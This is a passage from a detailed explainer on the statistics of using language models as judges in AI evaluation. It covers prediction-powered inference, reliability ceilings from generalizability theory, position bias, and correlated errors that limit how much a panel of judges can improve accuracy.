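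In simulated comparisons with 80 labeled SWE-bench tasks, tuned PPI narrowed the average interval only from 14.9 to 14.2 points, and untuned PPI widened it to 19.8. The judges' stated probabilities were consistently better than their yes/no verdicts in the MMLU test, but not on SWE-bench. Averaging three judges' verdicts raised τ for the difference only from 1.08 to 1.15. Whether panels can do better depends on how much the judges' errors overlap.

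Human preferences are another hard case. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human votes in a dataset of chatbot comparisons. If a model wins half its comparisons and the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, ρ² is 0.13 and τ is about 1.16. This judge also doesn't count as weaker under the definition, because its agreement is well above 50%.

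### Ways around the limit

The proof assumes that the evaluator chooses the labeled outputs at random, without regard to the judge's verdicts. A later version of the paper by Dorner and colleagues includes this assumption in the statement of the optimality result. Evaluators can instead label more of the outputs where the judge's verdict gives little information, then weight the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

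In principle, the gain can be large. The harsh judge in the example never passes a wrong answer, so an evaluator who knew this could use all 200 labels on the failed outputs. The variance would fall to a ninth of what 200 random labels give without the judge, so τ would be 9 instead of 1.8. This gain depends heavily on almost none of the passes being wrong. If 8 of every 800 passes were wrong, the best division of labels would give a τ of about 3. For the lenient judge, the best division raises τ only from 1.07 to 1.11, because its passes contain most of the wrong answers.

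Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends this kind of design, with more human ratings collected for the types of output where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. It is not yet common practice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes independent or otherwise fixed sampling. Li tried labeling a larger share of the SWE-bench tasks on which the judge gave the two versions different verdicts. The average interval was 15.0 points wide, slightly wider than with randomly selected tasks and tuned PPI.

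Evaluators can also give up unbiasedness, as in the constrained method described earlier, which can exceed the limit if the evaluator already knows p and q well. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead takes the bounds from the labeled outputs, using the range that contains each error rate with 75% probability. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, which is like having 10% more labels. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and applying separate bounds to each group lowered it by up to about 30%, like having 43% more. These are the best results, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

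The limit also assumes that the estimator ignores what the questions are about. An evaluator who knows each question's subject can apply PPI to each subject separately, and the limit then applies within each subject. In the earlier example with 500 programming and 500 law questions, the model answered 900 correctly and the judge graded 870 correctly, so the overall limit is 1.8. In law, the judge made 50 errors and the model 80, which raises the limit there to about 2.7. In programming, the judge was weaker than the model, and the limit is 1.92. The MMLU results suggest that separating questions by subject seldom makes a large difference, although a finer measure of which questions the judge can grade might help more.

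The most practical way to avoid the limit is to make judging easier than solving. Dorner and colleagues apply their theorem to tasks where the two are about equally hard, because only then does a less capable model tend to have an agreement rate below b. The proof uses only the agreement rate, so a small model with a correct reference answer can avoid the limit, as can a judge trained on many graded examples for one task. The limit also applies to a very capable model if it agrees with the true labels too rarely, and to poorly instructed crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

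### Uses that the limit does not affect

The theorem limits how many labels a judge can save in producing an unbiased estimate of a success rate. The judge's scores can still be useful for other purposes, such as ranking models that are far apart or choosing which outputs a person should check.

Even a small saving in labels can be worthwhile because judge scores are so cheap. At the price given earlier for GPT-5.6 Luna, grading 10,000 answers costs about $10. If each true label takes an hour of expert time, adding the harsh judge's scores to 200 true labels would save about 154 hours, and adding the lenient judge's would save about 15.

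## Why more test questions cannot make up for a single judge

Judge scores cost little, so an evaluator can gain precision by having the judge grade more questions, but only up to a point. If a judge favors some models over others, it will probably keep favoring them on the next thousand questions, so a longer test mostly measures that preference more precisely. Adding judges helps if their preferences differ, but judges with the same preference will produce the same wrong result.

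### How judges differ about the same models

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then graded all the answers, including their own. The table shows average scores out of 10 from three of the five judges.

| Evaluated model | Judge: Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.20 | 8.68 |
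| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.67 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 7.91 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 6.90 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 6.09 | 5.99 |

Averaged over the five models, the scores Qwen gives are only 0.17 points higher than those Claude gives. But Qwen scores itself 2.03 points higher than Claude does and scores Gemini 0.66 points lower, so Gemini leads Qwen by 2.69 points when Claude is the judge and ties with it when Qwen is.

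More grading did not fix this. In repeated trials, the researchers had one of the five judges, chosen at random, do all the grading. The model it ranked first differed from the whole panel's top model about half the time, whether the judge gave 5 or 50 verdicts per question. On MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, the top models differed about 20% of the time, and more grading again did not help.

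### Splitting the variance

Anand measured this effect with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variance of scores by source. The test is meant to measure a "system", which here means a model with a particular prompt configuration. A score can vary with the system, the question, the judge and every combination of these. It can also vary by chance when the same judge grades the same answer again.

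Several of these sources cancel when two systems answer the same questions and have the same judges. A hard question or a harsh judge, for example, lowers both scores. Four sources remain, and with Q questions, J judges and R repeats they add up to

error variance = σ²(system×question)/Q + σ²(system×judge)/J + σ²(system×question×judge)/(QJ) + σ²(repeat)/(QJR).

The first term arises because systems are good at different questions, and the second because judges favor different systems. The third covers preferences that a judge has only on certain questions. The reliability of the scores is then

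reliability = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + error variance).

A reliability of 1 means that other questions and judges of the same kind would give the same differences between systems. By convention, 0.8 is good enough.

Only the number of judges reduces the second term. With one judge and unlimited questions, the other three terms vanish, so reliability can rise no higher than

ceiling = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system×judge)).

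The algebra is standard, but Anand also measured the variances. The study tested 42 systems, made up of fourteen models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 5, using the same general instructions. The questions came from three benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand built for the study. The analysis covers about 350,000 judgments.

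For MT-Bench, the variance was 0.044 between systems, 0.286 for system×question and 0.267 for the three-way term. The paper's other results imply about 0.029 for system×judge and 0.1 for repeats. The table below applies the formulas to these numbers. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest gap between two systems that would be statistically significant, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

| Questions | Judges | Verdicts per system | Reliability | Smallest detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
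|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

With a single judge, going from 300 to 3,000 questions barely helps. Five judges on 80 questions give only 400 verdicts, but they do far better than one judge on 3,000 questions.

The number of questions still matters when there are several judges. Adding judges does not shrink the system×question term, so 30 MT-Bench questions can't give a reliability above 0.82 however many judges grade them. For this reason, reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges, as Anand found, while the table shows that five are enough with 80 questions. The best split on MT-Bench was 30 questions and four judges for a total of 120 verdicts per system, and 108 questions and ten judges for 1,080.

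Repeated grading by the same judge was not worth the cost at any budget. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much among three judges as across ten runs of one judge. An evaluator who only reruns the judge would therefore miss most of the disagreement. A rerun may also fail to produce a new response. In Anand's first attempt, the service that connected to the judges returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

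### Which judges count

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges are in the pool. Six of the nine judges were current models from two companies, at three levels of capability. Anand added the other three to see how they would affect the results: a deliberately weak judge, an older model of the kind used in published work, and a copy of one of the six run through another provider.

| Questions from | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
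|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions, with each judge scoring every answer three times.

The ceiling describes a judge picked at random from the pool, so one poor judge can lower it. A weak judge may give nearly every system the same score, as Qwen did in the earlier table. The gaps between its scores then differ from those of the other judges, which raises σ²(system×judge). Its flat scores also shrink the average gaps between systems, which lowers σ²(system). An outdated judge can have a similar effect if it gives its higher scores to different systems than the other judges do. On MT-Bench, leaving out only the older judge raised the ceiling from 0.600 to 0.649, and leaving out only the weak one raised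 it to 0.691. The extra copy made little difference, because a model's verdicts hardly depend on which provider runs it.

With the six current judges, one judge can therefore be enough on three of the four sets. The fourth, MT-Bench, falls just short of 0.8, but its margin of error (0.68 to 0.87) includes that value. More than half the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from the prompt configurations rather than the models, and when only the models are compared, the nine-judge ceiling falls from 0.600 to 0.404.

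An evaluator may choose to ignore other judges because every model on the benchmark gets the same one. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treats this as a legitimate choice that narrows the conclusion. If the judge is fixed, its preferences count as part of what the test measures, so they no longer lower the reliability. But the result then shows only which model that judge prefers, not which model capable judges in general would prefer.

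Most readers of a leaderboard want the broader claim, and the usual margin of error is too narrow for it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three judges and five wordings of the instructions to grade 4,676 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, then computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. The intervals contained the whole panel's average reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around one judge's average.

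### Published improvements are often smaller than the error

To see whether these limits matter in practice, Anand examined 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a judge to compare systems. A language model extracted the details, and a person who checked 30 of the papers without seeing its answers agreed with it 88% of the time. About 91% of the papers named the judge, but only 46% reported any measure of uncertainty and 20% stated whether the evaluation was repeated.

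Anand could convert 60 of the reported improvements to a 0–5 scale, and their median was 0.28 points. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Most of these benchmarks are not the ones used in the papers, so the fairest comparison is for the 17 improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54 points, the smallest difference that one judge can detect with MT-Bench's 80 questions.

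The 17 improvements may still be real. The 0.54 comes from the nine-judge pool, and the formula treats the two systems as unrelated, whereas many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge that favors one version probably favors the other too, so much of its preference cancels out, and smaller differences may be detectable. But readers cannot check this if a paper reports one judge's scores and no measure of uncertainty.

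Using three judges instead of one would barely improve the ordering at the top of a ranking. Neighboring systems in the top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average, and one judge would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

### Changing how the judge is asked

A better scoring template can help as much as a larger panel. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own template, which uses a 1–10 scale and gives the judge GPT-4's reference answers for math, reasoning and programming questions. On the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges that both versions shared, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3.

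Most of this gain came from larger gaps between the systems' scores. The smallest detectable difference, converted to the 0–5 scale, fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points. The test also didn't separate the effects of the scale, the wording and the reference answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), changing the scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points on a rating task, although the choice of judge model was the largest source of variation.

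Pairwise judging raised the ceiling much further. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986 (margin of error 0.934 to 1), and it was still at least 0.954 without the oldest models. Anand concludes that the low ceiling comes from pointwise scoring with a rubric, not from model judges in general.

But the order of the answers mattered. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The median improvement among 53 published win-rate comparisons was only 7.0 points, so an evaluation that always shows the new system first could produce an improvement of that size from position alone. Only 16% of the audited papers reported controlling for order. The advantage of coming first depends on the judge. The position biases that *Reliability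 without Validity* measured on MT-Bench correspond to an advantage of about 0.4 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge and 25 points when the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash is.

Even with both orders, one judge could detect only differences of about 10 points at the usual 500 to 805 questions, and 37 of the 53 published improvements were smaller. The reported system×judge variance of 0.0011 implies a limit of 9.2 points even with unlimited questions, although Anand attributes the problem to noise in win-or-lose outcomes over a few hundred questions. The limit is so high because the systems were very unequal, with win rates from 10% to 87%. A single judge can easily rank such systems but may still be unable to separate two close ones. The 9.2-point estimate is rough because it comes from 11 systems and four judges.

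### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability in this sense measures whether judges agree, not whether they are right. If they all favor the same systems for a bad reason, the formula counts that preference as a real difference between systems, and the ceiling rises. Suppose all nine judges shared a new preference that was unrelated to quality and added another 0.044 to the variance between systems on MT-Bench. The ceiling would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, even though half of the variance between systems would now be unrelated to quality. In the extreme case, judges that all grade against the same wrong answers could be perfectly reliable and still rank the models in exactly the reverse of their true order.

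Some of the improvement from MT-Bench's own template may come from this effect. Judges given the same reference answers should agree more, even when a reference is wrong, as it is for the triangle question described earlier.

Judges probably also share a preference for longer answers. Length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the three public sets, although longer answers may sometimes be better. In a simulation, Kishore gave every judge a preference for longer responses. The panel's reliability was still 0.93, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88. Only a direct test for length detected the preference.

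Real data show the same gap between agreement and correctness. Using SummEval, a set of human-rated article summaries from 16 systems, Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and then levelled off. The judges found 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19% for random guessing, and adding judges or articles did not raise that share.

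The experts agreed with one another less than the models did. By the same formula, the ceiling would be about 0.75 for a single expert and 0.88 to 0.93 for a single model judge. The models' greater agreement does not show that they are better judges, because they may simply share more preferences.

A judge can also be consistent because it misses important differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with edited texts. On a scale where 1 is ideal, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit didn't affect what they were supposed to judge, but only 0.319 for changing it when the edit did affect it.

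Other reliability statistics have a similar weakness. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the items, but a common reliability coefficient was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523). In simulations with the same error rate, this coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. One judge with one set of instructions also provides no estimate of its own σ²(system×judge), so finding the ceiling requires at least a second judge.

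High agreement with people does not fully prevent false findings either. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that, for many agreement measures, the risk of a false finding from raw judge scores is highest when the judge and the humans agree almost perfectly. This is likely because, when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic error looks statistically significant.

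### When scores stop separating models

Judge scores can also be useless because every model gets nearly the same one. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) found this in *Preserving What Matters* while choosing models to write summaries at the software company ServiceNow. GPT-4.1 judged eight models' summaries of 445 contracts. The models' average scores for avoiding invented claims, where 1 is perfect, differed by at most 0.00225. On three public datasets of 973 to 8,565 documents, five models' overall scores differed by at most 0.412 on a scale from 1 to 10. Judging more documents would only measure these small gaps more precisely.

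Fahimi and colleagues note that summaries with similar scores can differ in quality. They had GPT-4.1 list the facts, questions and details in each document and then check which of them each summary preserved. On the contracts, the share of details about people, products and other entities that the summaries preserved ranged from 14% for GPT-4o to 46% for GPT-4.1 mini. Three of the four general scores were nearly equal for these two models. The fourth, completeness, was 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for GPT-4.1 mini.

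A wider spread does not prove that the new measures are better, and the study has no human preferences to test them against. One measure multiplies the share of main facts that a summary keeps by the share of supporting facts that it leaves out. In one example, GPT-4o kept three of four main facts and two of three supporting ones, for a score of 0.25. A small in-house model kept only two main facts and one supporting fact but scored 0.33. Whether its summary is better depends on what the reader wants, but judges that all apply this formula will agree on which summary is better regardless of what the reader wants.

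The general scores did spread out in another test, where the models had to summarize several documents in 100 words. Their scores for avoiding invented claims fell from almost 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. The researchers read 30 low-scoring summaries and concluded that invented claims were not the main cause of the low scores. The judge had often treated missing detail as a sign of unsupported claims. The model with the highest overall score also broke the 100-word limit most often, though the study does not establish that the extra length caused its lead.

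## Errors that judges share

Pooling several judges' verdicts helps only if the judges make different mistakes. The usual argument for pooling is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: there are exactly two options, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. If an odd number k of judges are each right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

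Σ C(k, j) aʲ(1−a)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for j from (k+1)/2 to k,

where j is the number of judges that are right and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose them. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time reach 78% together, nine reach 90% and 25 reach 98%.

The independence condition fails if the judges find the same questions hard. If every judge has a 95% chance of grading an answer correctly on two thirds of the questions, but only a 20% chance on the other third, each judge is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of nine such judges is almost always right on the easier questions but right on only 2% of the harder ones, so the panel's accuracy is 67%, lower than any single member's. Weaker judges are at risk of this because most of them grade much worse on questions they cannot answer.

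### How many judges a panel is worth

The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same outputs. If each judge is wrong on 30% of outputs, both are wrong on 9% of outputs when φ = 0 and on 17% when φ = 0.39.

If each judge's error has variance v, the average error of k judges has variance v(1 + (k−1)φ)/k, where φ is now the mean over all pairs of judges. The average of n independent errors has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

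effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. The table compares φ = 0.391, the value found in a study of nine judges, with a hypothetical value about half as large.

| Judges on the panel | Effective number at φ = 0.391 | Effective number at φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
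| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 25 | 2.41 | 4.31 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 | 5.00 |

At the higher correlation, a panel of five judges is almost as informative as a panel of nine, and no panel is more informative than about 2.6 independent judges. For a panel of five or more, halving the correlation helps more than adding any number of judges.

### Nine judges from seven companies

The value of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). A panel of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two possible explanations of a situation. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. A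 fourth test used 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, which has preset labels.

To find out how well independent judges would perform, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, then simulated votes in which the judges erred at those rates but independently of one another. The simulation used separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, to account for some items being harder for all the judges.

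| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Shortfall (points) | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 1.99 |

On the three inference datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the simulation. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests and nearly matched it on MNLI. However, an evaluator needs true labels to know which judge is best. The best judge was Qwen3 32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Panel members averaged only 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so an evaluator without labels would still have done better to take the panel's vote than to pick a judge at random.

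All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than majority labels on the items where the judges disagreed, which were wrong 36.9% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. On MNLI, φ averaged 0.39 for pairs of judges from different companies and 0.44 for pairs from the same one. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the MNLI vote in six of nine cases, though mostly by less than a point.

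Standard ways of combining the verdicts also helped little. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on other labeled items raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, lowered the MNLI result to 70.7% but raised the AlphaNLI result from 88.7% to 89.5%. That AlphaNLI gain was the best result for either method, and it closed only about 11% of the shortfall. A third method, which uses the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

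Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about 2.2. The same results suggest a less pessimistic reading, because giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the shortfall on SNLI and 33% on AlphaNLI. The 11% therefore reflects the methods tested rather than a limit on what labels can achieve. The effective number also describes a panel whose members count equally, and it is little help in judging a panel with one clearly better member.

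A majority vote can help when its members are about equally accurate. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three versions of a classifier that identifies speakers in council meetings. The versions used the same underlying model with different input, and were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% accurate. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were unique to it. The majority vote reached 87.7%, one point above the best version. If the errors had been independent, it would have reached about 94% by Condorcet's formula, a gain of more than seven points.

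### Shared mistakes or doubtful labels

Some of the judges' errors on Kohli's inference datasets may not be errors, because the correct label is only the most common human opinion. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on just 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. All nine judges disagreed with the human label on 51 items, and 36 of these were in the most contested third of the data. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the human label. On average, 35% of the annotators had given the same answer as the panel.

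Ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 items with broad human agreement, the effective number was 2.67, higher than the 2.18 for the full set but still far below nine. Human disagreement also accounted for only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall when Kohli divided the items into three levels, and 13.5% with ten. These percentages are weaker evidence, because the simulation treats all items at a level as equally hard. If an item is clear to people but hard for every model, the resulting errors count as part of the shortfall. The 22-point shortfall is therefore measured against an ideal, and a better choice of judges might recover only a small part of it.

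Kohli also compared the judges with simulated panels of people, drawing ten labels for each item at random from the human distribution that had determined the correct answer. These panels reached effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8, and Kohli suggests that the problem is specific to language models. But the most common human answer is correct by definition, so the simulated people can never lean toward a wrong answer together, as the models often do. Drawing the labels separately for each item also removes any habits that an individual annotator has. A fair comparison would need people whose answers had no part in setting the correct labels.

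RewardBench avoids the problem of a human majority, but even a few wrong labels can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose nine judges err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the labels are wrong. On the mislabeled items, nearly all the judges will be right but will be marked wrong. The measured φ between their errors is then 0.33, and the effective number of judges is about 2.5.

A label error rate of 3% is plausible for such benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and JudgeBench. On 874 of the roughly 19,000 items, stronger models matched the official answer less often than weaker ones did. Of those 874, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. However, GPT-5.4 judged which items were faulty by weighing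 the opinions of several strong models, so it could have mistaken an error that all of them share for a faulty label. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which checked errors by hand, found that mislabeled or badly written questions caused most of the apparent model errors on most of the older benchmarks it examined.

Anyone who measures φ on a new benchmark should therefore first check the items that all the judges seem to get wrong. There are usually few of them, and they have a large effect on the result.

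### Different models, the same wrong answer

In the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models answering questions rather than judging. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong.

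| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Some of the similarities are still hard to explain. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

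Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often, while sharing a company added 2.2 points.

Wrong answer keys could produce part of this trend. For example, suppose two models make real mistakes independently, spread evenly over three wrong options, on a test where 3% of the keys are wrong. If each model is really right 60% of the time, they will give the same answer on 36% of the questions that both appear to get wrong. If each is right 95% of the time, that share rises to 89%, because most of the answers marked wrong for both models are then correct answers to questions with a wrong key.

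Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Both errors are typical of a judge that grades against its own answers.

The 60% figure can be used to estimate how much shared errors distort scores. Suppose that a judge is right on 80% of the questions and that, of any two models, including the judge, the better one is right wherever the other is. A model that is right on 60% of the questions then scores 72%, because it shares the judge's wrong answer on 12%. A model that is right on 90% scores 86%, so its true lead of 30 points shrinks to 14. Adding judges that give the same wrong answers would leave these scores unchanged. Kim and colleagues recommend using true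 labels to calibrate each combination of judge and evaluated model.

### Judges favor models like themselves

A judge may also favor other models that make mistakes similar to its own, so excluding it from grading its own answers does not remove this bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 evaluated models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

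Their similarity measure uses the formula for Cohen's κ but redefines its two terms. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models therefore do not count as similar just because both are right on most questions.

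In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. Across all models, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the evaluated model averaged 0.84. Better models are also more similar to a capable judge, which inflates this number. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was generally higher for smaller ones.

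Goel and colleagues have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores. To show that, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability. In a separate analysis of 130 models, they found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes, though wrong answer keys may also account for part of this trend. If the trend has continued since early 2025, it has become harder to assemble a panel of strong judges whose errors differ.

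### A floor under the error of large panels

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived how accurate an unlimited panel can become when its members' errors are correlated. Each member has a hidden score on each question,

Z = √h · U + √(1−h) · ξ,

and it gives the wrong answer if Z falls below a threshold. U is the same for all members and represents how easy the question is for models in general. ξ is each member's own luck, and h is the correlation between the hidden scores of two members. Both U and ξ follow a standard normal distribution.

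In a very large panel, the luck averages out. The majority is then wrong whenever U is so low that each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If every member is right with probability a, this happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−a) / √h),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are right 80% of the time, the error of an unlimited panel is 3% at h = 0.2, 13% at h = 0.55 and 19% at h = 0.9. At the last value, a panel of any size is barely better than one member. The hidden correlation h is larger than φ: for these members, h = 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about 0.33. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used a similar model for votes by 28 language models and also concluded that correlation leaves some error in committees of any size.

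Correlation of this kind has an even larger effect on unanimous mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 members that were each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. The rate rose to one in 2,000 at h = 0.2 and one in 66 at h = 0.5.

Since adding members cannot remove the floor, Turkmen and colleagues tried to choose better combinations of members. Their method starts with the model whose answers reveal most about the correct label, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new information. It can therefore choose a less accurate model over a better one that mostly repeats the others. Similar errors are sometimes useful, because a predictable pattern of errors can help identify the right answer.

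They tested the method on medical exam questions, rewritten as queries such as "Is the answer X?", where X was either correct or incorrect. A pointwise judge without a reference answer does a similar task. The five selected models came from four companies and together had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 17%, so the selected panel improved on its best member by less than one percentage point. Each selection used about 6,700 labeled queries. With that many labels, a benchmark builder could usually estimate a model's score precisely without any judge.

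### When every judge is wrong

Many ways of combining models, such as voting or sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, return one member's answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that all such rules fail when every member is wrong. If this happens on a share β of the questions, their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, and their gain over the best member is at most that member's error rate minus β. For example, if the best judge misgrades 10% of outputs and all the judges on the panel misgrade the same 4%, combining them can improve accuracy by at most six percentage points.

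The correlations between pairs of judges do not determine β, as a small example shows. Three judges each grade four answers.

| | Wrong verdicts in case 1 | Wrong verdicts in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | None | A, B and C |
| Answer 2 | A and B | A |
| Answer 3 | A and C | B |
| Answer 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each judge is wrong on two answers and each pair is wrong together on one, so φ is 0 and the effective number of judges is three. But the majority is right on only one answer in the first case and on three in the second. In the first case, at least one judge is right on every answer, so a perfect rule for choosing among them would make no mistakes. In the second, all three judges are wrong on the first answer, so no such rule could get it right. The effective number of judges therefore cannot replace a direct count of the answers on which all of them are wrong.

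In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, 67 models from 21 providers all seemed to fail on the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. That made β 5.2%, about 2.5 times what a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted, and the paper presented this as evidence of a weakness common to all 67 models.

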